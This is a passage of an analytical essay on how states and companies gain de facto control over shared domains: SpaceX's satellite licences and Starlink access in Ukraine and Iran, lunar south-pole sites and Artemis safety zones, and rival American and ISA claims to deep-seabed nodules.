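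TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* reports that the approval covers only backup radio links and the signals used to track and command the satellites. The satellites would fly between 500 and 1,002 km, though SpaceX had asked for altitudes up to 2,000 km. SpaceX must file a final plan for avoiding debris before using altitudes above 600 km. The satellites would communicate mostly by laser, which the ITU's radio rules do not cover. The international queue therefore gives other countries little influence over such a network, and one national regulator in effect decided whether a million satellites may be launched.

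In the last days of 2025, Chinese applicants also filed with the ITU for about 200,000 satellites, nearly all in two constellations of 96,714 each. Mediasat's *Китайські супутники та сміття виснажують апарати Starlink на орбіті* (2026) ("Chinese satellites and debris are wearing out Starlink's craft in orbit") treats Chinese networks as the most likely competition for Starlink. The FCC's deadlines for SpaceX follow the same timetable as the ITU's rule, which makes the Chinese and SpaceX plans easy to compare. The Chinese dates below are based on the assumption that the rule applies to all the frequencies in the filings.

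| Stage | China's filings | SpaceX's Starmind licence |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite (7 years) | End of 2032 | November 2033 |
| 10% (9 years) | About 20,000 by the end of 2034 | 100,000 by November 2035 |
| 50% (12 years) | About 100,000 by the end of 2037 | 500,000 by November 2038 |
| 100% (14 years) | About 200,000 by the end of 2039 | 1,000,000 by November 2040 |

Neither side is close to being able to do this. If Starmind satellites lasted five years, as Starlinks are meant to, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year to keep a million working. With 100 satellites on each rocket, that would mean 2,000 launches a year, about 12 times SpaceX's total for 2025. The company hopes Starship, its much larger reusable rocket, will make this affordable. It has told investors it may start launching data-centre satellites as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval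 for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. It has also warned them that the technology is unproven and may never make money, according to Via Satellite (2026).

A partial deployment could still matter. If SpaceX launched 100,000 satellites and then stopped, it would lose its claim to the rest under the licence but would have nine times as many satellites in orbit as Starlink has now. Blue Origin has also applied to launch orbital data centres and is still waiting for a decision.

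### Who decides where Starlink works

Starlink also gives its operator a form of control over people on the ground who depend on it, which Ukraine has experienced more than any other country. The Space Review calls broadband constellations "political infrastructure" because their operators decide where people can connect and on whose terms.

In 2022, Musk made most of the decisions about Ukraine's use of Starlink. SpaceX switched the service on in Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion, at the Ukrainian government's request. That September, Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.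 In early 2023, the company said it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. Musk has kept his personal control of SpaceX since its stock market listing. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he can decide any matter that needs shareholders' approval.

By early 2026 Russian forces were using smuggled Starlink terminals, some mounted on attack drones. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) reports that Ukraine and SpaceX responded with a speed limit, and by 31 January terminals in Ukraine stopped working above 90 km/h, which is slower than many of the drones fly. Days later SpaceX began to block every terminal not on a list of users approved by Ukraine. Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) report in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* that on 5 February Ukraine's defence minister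 said Russia's terminals had stopped working. Some Ukrainian units that had not registered also lost their connections.

In October, Ukrainian drones began losing their Starlink connections when they flew above a certain speed. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) reports the first complaints on the 14th, from an adviser to President Zelensky and the prominent volunteer Serhii Sternenko. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) puts the limit at 160 km/h that morning and 60 to 80 km/h the next day, before it rose again. Western media quoted unnamed sources who said the Trump administration, then in a dispute with Zelensky, was behind the restrictions. Katola's *New Starlink restrictions disrupt Ukrainian drone missions* (2026) reports a similar suspicion from Sternenko. The administration's role is likely but unproven,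 since nobody has published an order. It would fit Zelensky's account of an earlier request, reported in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*, in which his defence ministry asked Washington as well as SpaceX for permission to use the network over Russia.

Ukraine is the legal sovereign and pays for Starlink, but it can't make the service work where SpaceX or Washington does not want it to. This control has little to do with AI. SpaceX can tell where each terminal is and how fast it is moving, so it can restrict service with a list of approved terminals and a speed limit. SpaceX has this power because Starlink has no substitute. OneWeb has too few satellites to carry the same traffic, and the European Union's planned network of about 290 will not be ready until around 2030.

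Iran has the opposite complaint, that Starlink works where the government does not want it. The ITU's rules forbid anyone to run a transmitter, including a Starlink dish, in a country without a licence from its government. Iran never issued one, but in December 2022 Musk said that almost 100 terminals were active there. Iran complained to the ITU, whose Radio Regulations Board found that the service broke the rules and asked the United States and Norway, which had submitted Starlink's filings, to have the terminals disabled. The service continued because the board cannot force a government or company to comply.

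Iran has had more success on the ground, where it has confiscated dishes, jammed signals and made using the network a crime. A state can therefore deny part of a satellite service to its own people without having any satellites, but it has to find the dishes one at a time, while SpaceX could turn them all off at once.

### The equatorial countries' claim

In December 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and other equatorial countries issued the Bogotá Declaration, which claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory, about 35,800 km up. They argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity, so it was a natural resource of the countries beneath it and not part of outer space. Under the declaration, other states would need their permission to keep a satellite there.

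The rest of the world ignored the equatorial countries' claim. Few lawyers accepted the argument about gravity, which would apply just as well to the Moon, and the Outer Space Treaty already barred national appropriation. Nor could the countries enforce their claim, because none of them could launch a satellite into the orbit or remove anyone else's. An American rocket had launched Indonesia's first communications satellite that July. The equatorial countries claimed sovereignty without reach, presence or the ability to exclude others, so nobody had a reason to ask for their permission.

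The countries without rockets failed to win title, but their protest helped change the allocation rules. Developing countries kept arguing that rich countries would take all the good positions, and in 1988 governments agreed on a plan that reserves at least one geostationary position, with frequencies, for every country. No such plan exists for low orbits.

### Whether SpaceX has appropriated its orbits

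SpaceX has made no claim like the one in the Bogotá Declaration, but it has far more control over orbit than the countries that did. Some scientists think it has already taken more than the law allows. In TechRider's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025* ("Starlink avoided over 300,000 satellite collisions in 2025"), Samantha Lawler, an astronomer at the University of Regina in Canada, says that SpaceX practically controls the orbit where most of its satellites fly, and that this part of space is occupied although the treaty promises access to everyone.

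SpaceX does not seem to be keeping other operators out of orbit. In the half-year to May 2026, other operators' satellites, apart from those covered by standing agreements, moved out of the way of a Starlink fewer than 20 times. In most other cases SpaceX moved, including more than 1,700 times for a rival's satellite. Five of the ten objects that its satellites dodged most often were Chinese, and SpaceX complains that Chinese operators often share neither their satellites' paths nor a contact address. SpaceX could give way less often, though, and a small operator would then have to do the dodging.

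Other states have not accepted Starlink's position. China complained to the United Nations in 2021 that its space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites. But other states mostly accept the ITU's system of priority, so SpaceX has a firmer hold on its frequencies than on its orbital shells.

Those who deny that this is appropriation point out that filings lapse, satellites fall out of orbit and rivals are launching their own. The first point is weaker than it looks, because a filing lapses only if the operator launches too slowly, and SpaceX is the company least likely to lose rights that way.

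The argument that orbital decay limits a constellation's hold on its orbits is stronger at Starlink's current altitudes. SpaceX brought down 260 satellites in the six months to May 2026 and retired another 349, according to TechSpot (2026). A network of 11,000 satellites that each last five years needs about 2,200 replacements a year. If SpaceX stopped launching, most of its shells would be empty within a few years. Unlike a fort on a reef, which can outlast the navy that built it, a constellation lasts only as long as its owner keeps paying for launches.

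SpaceX's rivals are also launching satellites. Amazon's network is growing, and at least two Chinese operators are building large ones. But Amazon relies partly on SpaceX's rockets, and this became harder to avoid in May, when a New Glenn, another rocket Amazon has booked, exploded. China has its own rockets, so it is the only rival that could fill orbital shells at scale without an American company's help, but it doesn't yet have a reusable rocket that flies nearly as often as Falcon 9.

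On present evidence, SpaceX has satellites in the best low orbits and a strong claim to its frequencies. This makes entry more expensive for others but doesn't bar them, so it falls short of de facto control over who may use low orbit. Starmind could change this, because failed satellites take much longer to fall from higher orbits. SpaceX expects a satellite that failed at 462 km to fall within about ten months, while one that fails near 1,000 km can stay up for centuries. Its latest report lists four satellites, out of about 10,000, that could no longer be steered out of orbit. At the same rate, a million satellites would produce roughly 800 such failures a year. Enough failures at the higher altitudes could accidentally deny those shells to everyone.

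## The lunar south pole

A lander on the Moon stays where it landed, whereas a satellite network disappears within years if its owner stops launching replacements. Good sites on the Moon are also much scarcer than room in low orbit. Only a few of the Moon's 38 million square kilometres, near the poles, get almost constant sunlight, and China and the United States both want to build beside them.

### Sunlit ridges and icy craters

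The Moon's axis tilts by only about 1.5 degrees, compared with 23.5 for the Earth's, so at the lunar poles the Sun circles close to the horizon all year. Sunlight rarely leaves the highest ridges and never reaches the floors of some deep craters. Most of the Moon has two weeks of darkness at a time, and near the equator the temperature swings by about 300°C between day and night. A machine on a polar ridge avoids most of the darkness and the temperature swings, so it can run on solar panels with far fewer batteries.

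Astronomers call these ridges peaks of eternal light, a slight exaggeration, since Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski (2016) knew of none near the south pole with permanent light. *The Peaks of Eternal Light*, their paper, puts the ridges' total area at about one square kilometre. At ground level, each patch that gets sunlight more than 70% of the time covers only a few hundred square metres. Panels mounted 10 metres up could get sunlight more than 90% of the time across an area of 200 by 500 metres.

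Taller equipment might make more ridges usable. Elvis, Krolikowski and Milligan (2021), in *Concentrated Lunar Resources*, suggest that solar towers a kilometre high may be feasible in the Moon's weak gravity. But because the Sun is so low at the pole, a tower would cast a very long shadow, and one state's tower could block sunlight from another's.

The dark craters cover much more ground, thousands of square kilometres, and the largest are about 50 km wide. Their floors stay below −180°C, cold enough for surface ice to survive in a vacuum. Future crews could turn the ice into drinking water, oxygen or rocket fuel. But instruments in orbit have found signs of surface ice in only 3.5% of these cold traps, according to the 2021 paper. Some estimates run to a billion tonnes of water, though that figure is highly uncertain and nobody has drilled to check it. A billion tonnes could supply a city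 of a million people for a thousand years if they recycled it as well as the International Space Station does.

Mining ice takes power, so the best site is a sunlit ridge next to an icy crater. Shackleton crater, close to the pole, may offer both. *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology* (Mehta, 2026) lists Chinese, American, European and Indo-Japanese missions, all heading for latitudes between about 85 and 89 degrees south. The ground south of 85 degrees covers about 72,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the Republic of Ireland, so most of these missions can stay apart. They will get in each other's way only if they target the same ridge or the same ice.

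### How one wire could hold a ridge

In their 2016 paper, Elvis and colleagues argued that a state could take a sunlit ridge for itself with little more than a wire. The wire would serve as the antenna of a radio telescope for studying the Sun at wavelengths longer than 10 metres, which the Earth's atmosphere blocks. A small rover would unroll at least 100 metres of bare wire and hang it on posts a few metres high. At that length, the antenna could measure the direction of a 10-metre wave to within about 6 degrees. A polar ridge suits the telescope because the Sun is almost always in view, and unbroken data are much easier to analyse.

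The state would then rely on the Outer Space Treaty, which opens every installation on the Moon to visitors from other states but requires them to avoid interfering with an installation's normal operations. Electrical equipment near the antenna would spoil the signal, and a passing rover could knock over the posts, which would not be firmly anchored. The state could therefore object to every visit without claiming sovereignty. Elvis and colleagues concluded that this would give it "everything that matters in terms of appropriation and effective control". It could also offer to move the wire in return for concessions elsewhere on the Moon.

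Other states would probably call the telescope a pretext. They might ask why it was not at the north pole, which has larger and sunnier ridges. A similar argument succeeded in 2014, when the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's whaling in the Antarctic was not for scientific research and ordered Japan to stop. But Japan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The United States, China and Russia have not, so a similar case against them would need their consent.

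The lack of a judge also weakens the owner's position. If a rival drove a rover up to the wire and ruined the data, the owner could complain of interference but would have no more remedy than the states it had shut out. The wire would keep rivals away only while they were unwilling to be seen wrecking an experiment or feared the same treatment.

Elvis and colleagues added two more methods in 2021. A state could arrange the solar panels and batteries it needs in a ring around a resource and connect them with cables strung on poles. A wheeled rover could not cross the ring without doing damage, though one with legs might step over it. A fence built only to exclude others would be unlawful, but the ring would also supply power. A state could also place several infrared telescopes in an icy crater. Their mirrors must stay open to space, and dust from a nearby mine would coat them, so a few telescopes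 might close a whole crater to miners. Elvis and colleagues suggest keeping the dry craters for astronomy and most of the icy ones for mining.

None of these schemes needs advanced AI. In 2016 Elvis and colleagues thought a state could install the antenna within years, because landers and small rovers already existed, but nobody has tried it in the ten years since.

### From a reactor to a perimeter

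In January 2023 Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, told Politico that China might tell others to keep out of the parts of the Moon richest in resources. The same fear helped shape NASA's plans for a lunar reactor in 2025. On 31 July of that year Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, signed a directive that, according to the copy in NASA Watch's *lets do nukes on the moon* (2025), required the agency to have a reactor of at least 100 kilowatts ready to launch by the end of 2029. A reactor works in the dark, so its owner can settle near the ice without holding a sunlit ridge.

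Duffy cited China as one reason to hurry. China and Russia's joint reactor could be on the Moon as early as 2033, according to ANS's *NASA, DOE solidify collaboration on a lunar surface reactor*. The directive warned that the first country to place a reactor there "could potentially declare a keep-out zone" and hamper American plans. Scientific American traces this fear to the treaty's duty of due regard, which implies that states should not encroach on each other's sensitive equipment.

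If that reasoning is right, the United States would gain the same power by landing a reactor first. Duffy seemed to want that power when he told reporters in August that "we want to get there first and claim that for America". When SpacePolicyOnline asked whether American policy had changed, NASA replied that he meant "claiming America's continued position as the preeminent leader in space", according to the site's *In Moon Race with China, Duffy Wants Fission Surface Power*. His date for the reactor looks ambitious. According to the directive, NASA had spent over $200 million on such reactors since 2000 without making significant progress towards one that could fly.

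On 24 March 2026 NASA presented a ten-year plan for a Moon base in three phases. In the first phase it would send robots and then, from 2028, astronauts. It would build permanent infrastructure, including a power grid, from 2029 into the early 2030s, and crews would start staying for long periods later in the 2030s. A White House order also directs NASA to establish a permanent outpost by 2030, according to *The US and China are planning Moon bases* (Srivastava, Claeys and colleagues, 2026).

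The drones that might mark the base's perimeter are part of MoonFall, a NASA mission in the first phase. JPL's *Introducing MoonFall, NASA's Lunar Drone Mission* (2026) describes four drones that will fly up to 50 km each and photograph the terrain, including craters that sunlight never reaches. They have one lunar day, about 14 Earth days, before their fuel freezes and they can no longer fly, though they should be able to power back on and contact Earth when the Sun returns. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Awards Initial Moon Base Rover and Lander Contracts* (2026) reports that NASA then plans to leave them parked at the corners of the perimeter.

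NASA's programme manager expects the base to cover hundreds of square miles. Shackleton crater is less than 15 miles across and covers less than 180 square miles, so the base could take in all of it. At the press conference on 26 May, a reporter asked NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, whether the perimeter would be a safety zone. Starlust's *Can NASA restrict China's access around its Moon Base?* quotes his reply: "I think it's important for us to get there first." He added that NASA was very mindful of the Outer Space Treaty, would respect other nations' equipment and expected the same in return. Mehta describes the perimeter as a safety zone, but Isaacman did not confirm this.

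China had meanwhile prepared Chang'e 7, a mission to the same crater with an orbiter, a lander, a rover and a "hopper" that can jump into places a rover cannot reach. CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* notes that the mission carries tools to drill for ice and analyse it on the spot, which American missions will not attempt before 2027. China planned to launch Chang'e 7 on 24 August 2026 but called off the launch the evening before. Clubic's *Course à la Lune* ("Race to the Moon") suggests that a tropical storm caused the cancellation. The launch window for the south pole is so narrow that a few days' delay postpones a launch by at least a month, and the mission will now leave in early 2027 at the earliest.

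On 23 September Isaacman told a conference in Houston that the United States "may have dodged a bullet". He said that Chang'e 7 would have gone to Shackleton and "could have potentially denied access to some of the most interesting spots", according to NDTV's *NASA Chief Warns China Could Lock US Out Of Lunar South Pole*.

Like Duffy's, this warning was a guess about what China might do. A small lander that drills for ice would not by itself stop anyone from landing elsewhere on a rim tens of kilometres long. It would block the best spots only if China told others to stay away and they did. No state has yet enforced an exclusion at the south pole or placed anything there that could enforce one. Qubit's *A NASA vezetője szerint Kína kizárhatta volna az USA-t* ("NASA's chief says China could have shut out the US") notes that no craft has made a soft landing at the pole itself. The American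 lander Athena came down 160 km away in March 2025 and tipped over.

China may still arrive first. Blue Origin's large cargo lander, which will carry two NASA instruments to the Shackleton area, is due to launch in spring 2027, and Chang'e 7 could launch before it. Isaacman said NASA had not been developing hopping drones eight months earlier, so China had a short lead in this kind of robot. Launch dates have mattered more than robotics so far, and a storm may have delayed China by several months.

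Dinner (2026) reports in *Should Artemis IV astronauts actually land near the moon's south pole?* that NASA astronaut Victor Glover, who piloted Artemis II around the Moon, would prefer that the first crew land somewhere easier and safer than the pole, perhaps near the equator. He has a good case if the aim is to get people down and back alive, but a landing at the equator would do nothing to secure a polar ridge.

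### What the safety-zone clause allows

The Artemis Accords are the best guide to what the United States would say if it declared a zone. By June 2026, 67 countries had signed these non-binding principles, but China had not.

Gilbert, in *Safety Zones for Lunar Activities under the Artemis Accords*, a 2021 preprint from the Open Lunar Foundation, summarises the clause and quotes its four principles. A state with a safety zone gives notice of its activity and coordinates with others to avoid harmful interference. The principles are:

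- Its size should reflect the operation and its surroundings.
- The state should set that size reasonably, using commonly accepted scientific and engineering principles.
- The zone should change as the operation changes, and it ends when the operation ceases.
- The state should promptly tell the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General when it creates, alters or ends a zone.

The clause does not bar others from a safety zone. Another paragraph commits the signatories to respect free access to all areas of the Moon when they use safety zones. On a plain reading, a Chinese operator could drive through an American zone if it announced its plans and agreed on a safe route.

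The clause could still lead to exclusion, because the ridges are smaller than the distances engineers recommend. In 2021 a lander could easily miss its target by a few hundred metres. Elvis and colleagues calculated that existing equipment needed a clear area about a kilometre across to keep the chance of a newcomer landing there to 1 in 10. NASA recommended a distance of 2 km in every direction, which would cut the risk to 0.3%. The table compares these zones with a larger, unsourced one reported by NDTV and with a 300-square-mile base, which is one reading of "hundreds".

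| Basis for the zone | Size | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Landing error, 1-in-10 risk | 1 km across | 0.8 sq km |
| NASA's recommended distance from a landing | 2 km in every direction | 13 sq km |
| Upper figure in NDTV's report | 5 km in every direction | 79 sq km |
| Moon base of 300 square miles | 28 km by 28 km | 777 sq km |

Each of these zones is large enough to contain a sunlit ridge 500 metres long. An operator that set its zone on engineering grounds alone could therefore end up with the whole ridge to itself, without intending to exclude anyone.

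The largest zone, at 777 square kilometres, would be much harder to justify. It would cover about 60 times the area of one of NASA's recommended landing zones. If NASA declared everything inside the perimeter a safety zone while it had only a few landers there, the zone would not reflect the operation, and NASA would break the first principle of its own Accords.

An operator could cite dust to justify almost any radius unless an outsider checked its figures. A landing rocket blasts rock and dust outwards, and the finest particles leave the Moon altogether, so no distance is completely safe. Heavier landers make the problem worse.

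The time limit is also a weak constraint, because a zone lasts as long as its operation. A power station may run for decades, and its operator can replace old equipment before it fails. NASA wants the base to be permanent. An operator could also agree to coordinate and then reject every date a rival proposed, calling each one unsafe. Elvis and colleagues point out that the treaty calls for consultations but provides no forum for them.

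An operator that wanted to avoid excluding others could publish the calculations behind its zone and set a date to review it. States could share landing pads, which would reduce the dust and let newcomers land closer. A rival could also land outside the zone and send in a rover, though it would carry much less equipment than a lander. The best safeguard may be a rival's own base nearby. Each side would then have a reason to keep its zones small, because the other could claim equally large ones.

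### What autonomous machines add

Autonomous machines let a state scout a site, mark it and start work there before it can safely land a crew. NASA's new crewless rovers, for example, can drive up to 200 km. The duty of due regard covers equipment even if no one lives beside it, so a few robots could oblige others to be careful around a site for years before anyone builds a base there.

The MoonFall drones are also cheap. The American company Firefly will deliver them under a $75 million contract, which excludes the launch but is still a tiny fraction of the base's expected cost. Four drones could mark the corners of a 300-square-mile square, because each corner is about 20 km from the centre and each drone can fly 50 km.

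But a parked drone is weak evidence of presence. It cannot move once its fuel has frozen, and it cannot keep anyone out. Under the Accords, a safety zone ends when the operation it protects ends, so NASA would have to show that the drones were still doing something useful, such as guiding landers by radio, and not just marking the perimeter of a site where it hopes to build.

Better autonomy also helps latecomers. A lander that is ten times as accurate needs a landing zone with a hundredth of the area, so better navigation undermines one of the main reasons for keeping others at a distance, though it doesn't solve the problem of the dust that landings kick up. A rival with good software could also land on a rough slope that the first arrival had left empty, or walk a robot over its cables.

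AI has played a modest part in this so far. MoonFall builds on Ingenuity, a small helicopter that left Earth before today's AI models existed and made 72 flights on Mars between 2021 and 2024. More capable AI might let robots build and repair a base with little help from Earth, which would make a presence much cheaper to maintain. Landers would still have to deliver the robots and their spare parts.

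### Chinese objections and proposals for sharing

Chinese scholars have objected less to safety zones themselves than to the Accords letting each state set its own. Mingyan Nie of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics asks who is qualified to judge an operation and its surroundings, and which scientific principles should apply. According to Starlust, he still thinks safety zones may become the first practical way for states to avoid interfering with one another. He also thinks China needs to negotiate detailed rules for them with the United States.

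Another critic, Wang, worries that the zones could become spheres of influence. He prefers a text that an international group meeting in The Hague adopted in 2019, which he thinks takes more account of states that arrive later. Gilbert notes that the Hague text lets a state restrict access for a limited time. But the text provides for international consultations when zones overlap or states disagree about access, which would answer part of Nie's question.

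The two governments have few ways to settle any of this. An American law, the Wolf Amendment, largely prevents NASA from working with China. A working group at the United Nations is discussing the use of lunar resources, and China set out its views there in 2024. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026) describes the governance of lunar resources as still undeveloped, and predicts that the group will clarify whether parts of the Antarctic or seabed systems could serve as a model. Thailand, one of the few countries that have joined both the Accords and China's lunar base project, has tried to bring the two sides together, according to Mehta.

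Private groups have concentrated on procedures that rivals could follow without a treaty. Gilbert proposes defining a safety zone as the circumstances in which an operator believes others must consult it before they act. Such a zone would call for consultation rather than exclude others. It could surround a moving rover, follow a planned route or last only a few hours. Gilbert also wants states to publish their planned activities as well as the areas where they want others to take care, because an operator cannot know every hazard that another operator's machine might bring. He works through three cases: a base with a mine, a nuclear reactor and an area that must stay free of radio noise. The last case closely resembles the problem of the wire on the ridge.

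The Open Lunar Foundation has since started the Lunar Ledger, a project that collects data on lunar missions. Mehta supports the foundation's approach, though he discloses in jatan.space's *Moon Monday #287* that he does work for it. Shared data would help two operators that both want to avoid an accident, but it would do much less to persuade an operator that already has the best ridge and wants to keep it.

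Elvis and colleagues have proposed firmer limits. In 2016 they suggested that states hold sunlit ridges under licences that expire unless renewed, perhaps with compensation for the states left out. They doubted that governments would agree on a treaty, so they also offered two tests that scientists could apply without one. An experiment should affect a site no more than its scientific aim requires, and its owner should take reasonable steps to avoid shutting others out. A wire that closed a whole ridge for a minor study would fail both. In 2021 they added that the first operators at a site could try a small registry of priority rights there before anyone set up a global one.

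In the journal *Global Environmental Politics*, Florian Rabitz and Xiao-Shan Yap call for a temporary moratorium on industrial activity on the Moon until there are rules for it (reported on 20 November in Pultarova, 2026, *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*). Rabitz expects that whoever first builds large infrastructure will entrench its position and define exclusive zones, according to bb.lv's *Луна — не Дикий Запад* (2026) ("The Moon is not the Wild West"). He and Yap cite as a precedent the ban on mining in Antarctica, which governments agreed to before anyone had started mining there. Nobody is mining the Moon yet either, but the United States and China both plan to use lunar ice, and each would have to trust the other to wait.

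The moratorium would also leave a large gap because it exempts scientific missions that have a sound justification. A state could obey it and still occupy the best ridge with a telescope. China could describe Chang'e 7 as a justified scientific mission, and NASA could say the same of MoonFall.

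## Seabed mining and mineral supply

Unlike the Moon, the deep seabed already has an international body that assigns sites. Miners are most interested in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt that lie loose on the ocean floor, mostly four to six kilometres down. The best-known field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. No navy guards it, but to mine the nodules an operator has to know where they are most concentrated and have a machine that can bring them up.

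### Contracts without a mining code

The International Seabed Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001. According to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, 17 contracts in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover 1.23 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of France.

A contract runs for 15 years, and the Authority can extend it by up to five years at a time. It gives the holder the sole right to explore for nodules in its area, and priority over other applicants if it later asks to mine there. A company also needs a member state to sponsor and supervise it. An applicant normally submits an area big enough for two mines, with its survey data. The Authority assigns it one half and reserves the other for developing countries, which also receive the survey data for that half. The Canadian firm The Metals Company (TMC) entered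 the zone through such reserved areas. Its subsidiaries NORI, sponsored by Nauru, and TOML, sponsored by Tonga, hold contracts there.

These contracts reverse the usual order of the five steps, because the Authority's members accept a contractor's exclusive rights before the contractor has put a mining machine on the seabed.

But no contractor can start mining yet, because the Authority has not finished its mining code, which will set the rules on royalties, inspection and environmental damage. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority until July 2023 to complete the code. The Authority's council delayed the rules again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The full assembly's meeting then ended without agreement, and more than 45 states now want a moratorium, as dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026)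 ("Deep-sea mining") reports.

### The American route

Trump's executive order *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (24 April 2025) described American leadership in seabed minerals as a core national security and economic interest. It told agencies to speed up licensing, including for the seabed beyond national waters. TMC's subsidiary TMC USA applied for a mining permit five days later. By Alberts and Alegría's count, at least seven companies have since filed about a dozen applications. American claims in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone now cover about half as much seabed as the Authority's contracts there.

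The applications rely on a 1980 law that Congress meant as a stopgap while governments negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued four exploration licences under it in 1984, and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin still holds two.

Until 2026 a company needed an exploration licence before it could apply for a mining permit. A rule that NOAA published on 21 January lets it apply for both at once. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) justifies the change partly on the grounds that autonomous underwater vehicles, better sensors, machine learning and AI have made mapping the seabed substantially more efficient. NOAA does not estimate how much of the improvement came from AI, and it gives as much weight to decades of surveys by governments and companies.

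NOAA gives priority to the first company to file an application that substantially complies with the law. As with satellite frequencies, filing quickly can therefore be as useful as moving quickly at sea. TMC USA filed its combined application the day after the rule came out, and enlarged the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

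By late November 2026, NOAA had not issued any mining permits. It had been due to decide by the end of October whether to certify TMC USA's application. Certification would mean that the company had the money and technology for its plan and that the plan met the law's requirements. NOAA moved the date to mid-December after receiving more than 1,600 public comments, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026). An environmental review and a final decision would follow. Van Dyke's pro-industry newsletter *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* reports that a senior NOAA official promised a first permit within 12 months.

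NOAA has already certified a separate TMC USA application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres. Conservation groups sued over that decision on 30 September. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the groups say NOAA withheld the documents the public needed to judge the application.

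### What an American permit can secure

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, a seabed mining permit is exclusive only against other American citizens and against companies from "reciprocating states", countries the United States has designated as having compatible rules.

| Who might get in the way | What the permit does |
|---|---|
| Another American company | Bars it from the site |
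| A company from a reciprocating state | Bars it from the site |
| A company from any other country | Nothing directly; the Secretary of State must use "all peaceful means" to settle the dispute |
| A foreign court or customs office that rejects the miner's title | Nothing |

Under the U.S. *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act*, the permit also lets its holder own and sell the nodules. But in the same act, the United States disclaims sovereignty, exclusive rights and ownership over any part of the deep seabed.

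The American government's legal argument has the same limit. NOAA says that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, which a state must exercise with reasonable regard for others. *USA statement for ISA Assembly July 2025* (2025) repeats the American position from 1982 that the convention's mining rules are "purely contractual", so they bind only the states that joined. If that is right, an American company may take nodules without the Authority's permission. But if China withdrew from the convention, a Chinese company would be equally free to take nodules from the same site.

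The International Seabed Authority says that its rules bind everyone. Its *Media FAQs* (2025) argues that the United States itself treats the convention as customary law, and notes that the country signed a 1994 agreement on the seabed rules but never ratified it. The American reply has some force, because international law generally exempts a state from a custom that it consistently opposed while the custom was forming. The United States has opposed this one since the early 1980s, although signing the 1994 agreement makes its record less consistent.

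A permit could do more to help a company raise money than to keep foreigners out, since investors want official assurance that the company may work a site. At the end of September, TMC had about $123 million in cash and credit and was spending $19.4 million a quarter on operations. At that rate the money would last about a year and a half, not counting the cost of a full-scale mine. Two American agencies are considering support for its planned processing plant in Texas. TMC's shares rose 13% in morning trading on 9 November, when it announced the new date for NOAA's permit decision, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

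### Who would have to accept the nodules

Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, objected within a week of the executive order. In her *Statement on the US Executive Order* (2025), she said that no state may mine the deep seabed outside the convention, and that the convention's members have a duty not to recognise anyone's rights over minerals taken that way.

This duty could affect TMC's first shipments. The 1980 law normally requires a company to process its nodules in the United States, but NOAA can grant exceptions. TMC doubts its Texas plant will be ready in time and may use a Japanese company's plant in Hachinohe instead. Japan belongs to the convention, so if its government shared Carvalho's view, it could refuse the cargo. TMC would then have nodules it could not yet turn into metal.

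China's foreign ministry said in April 2025 that the American order violated international law. The state newspaper Global Times later warned of illegal plunder of humanity's common heritage in *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*. The newspaper supported a plan for the Authority's assembly to request an opinion on mining by non-members from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a court that hears cases under the convention. The assembly seems not to have requested one. According to dpa-AFX, the environmental group WWF said the assembly's only important decision besides the budget was to let mining companies attend as provisional observers. China is also defending its own interests, as its companies and agencies hold five exploration contracts, more than those of any other country.

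TMC has tried to keep its rights under both systems. Parts of the area that TMC USA wants to mine overlap with the contracts of NORI and TOML, so its main rival at those sites under the Authority's rules is a sister company. In July 2026 the Authority extended NORI's contract despite objections from environmental groups, as Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace* reports. NORI can therefore still keep the Authority's other contractors out of its area, and an American permit would also keep out other American companies.

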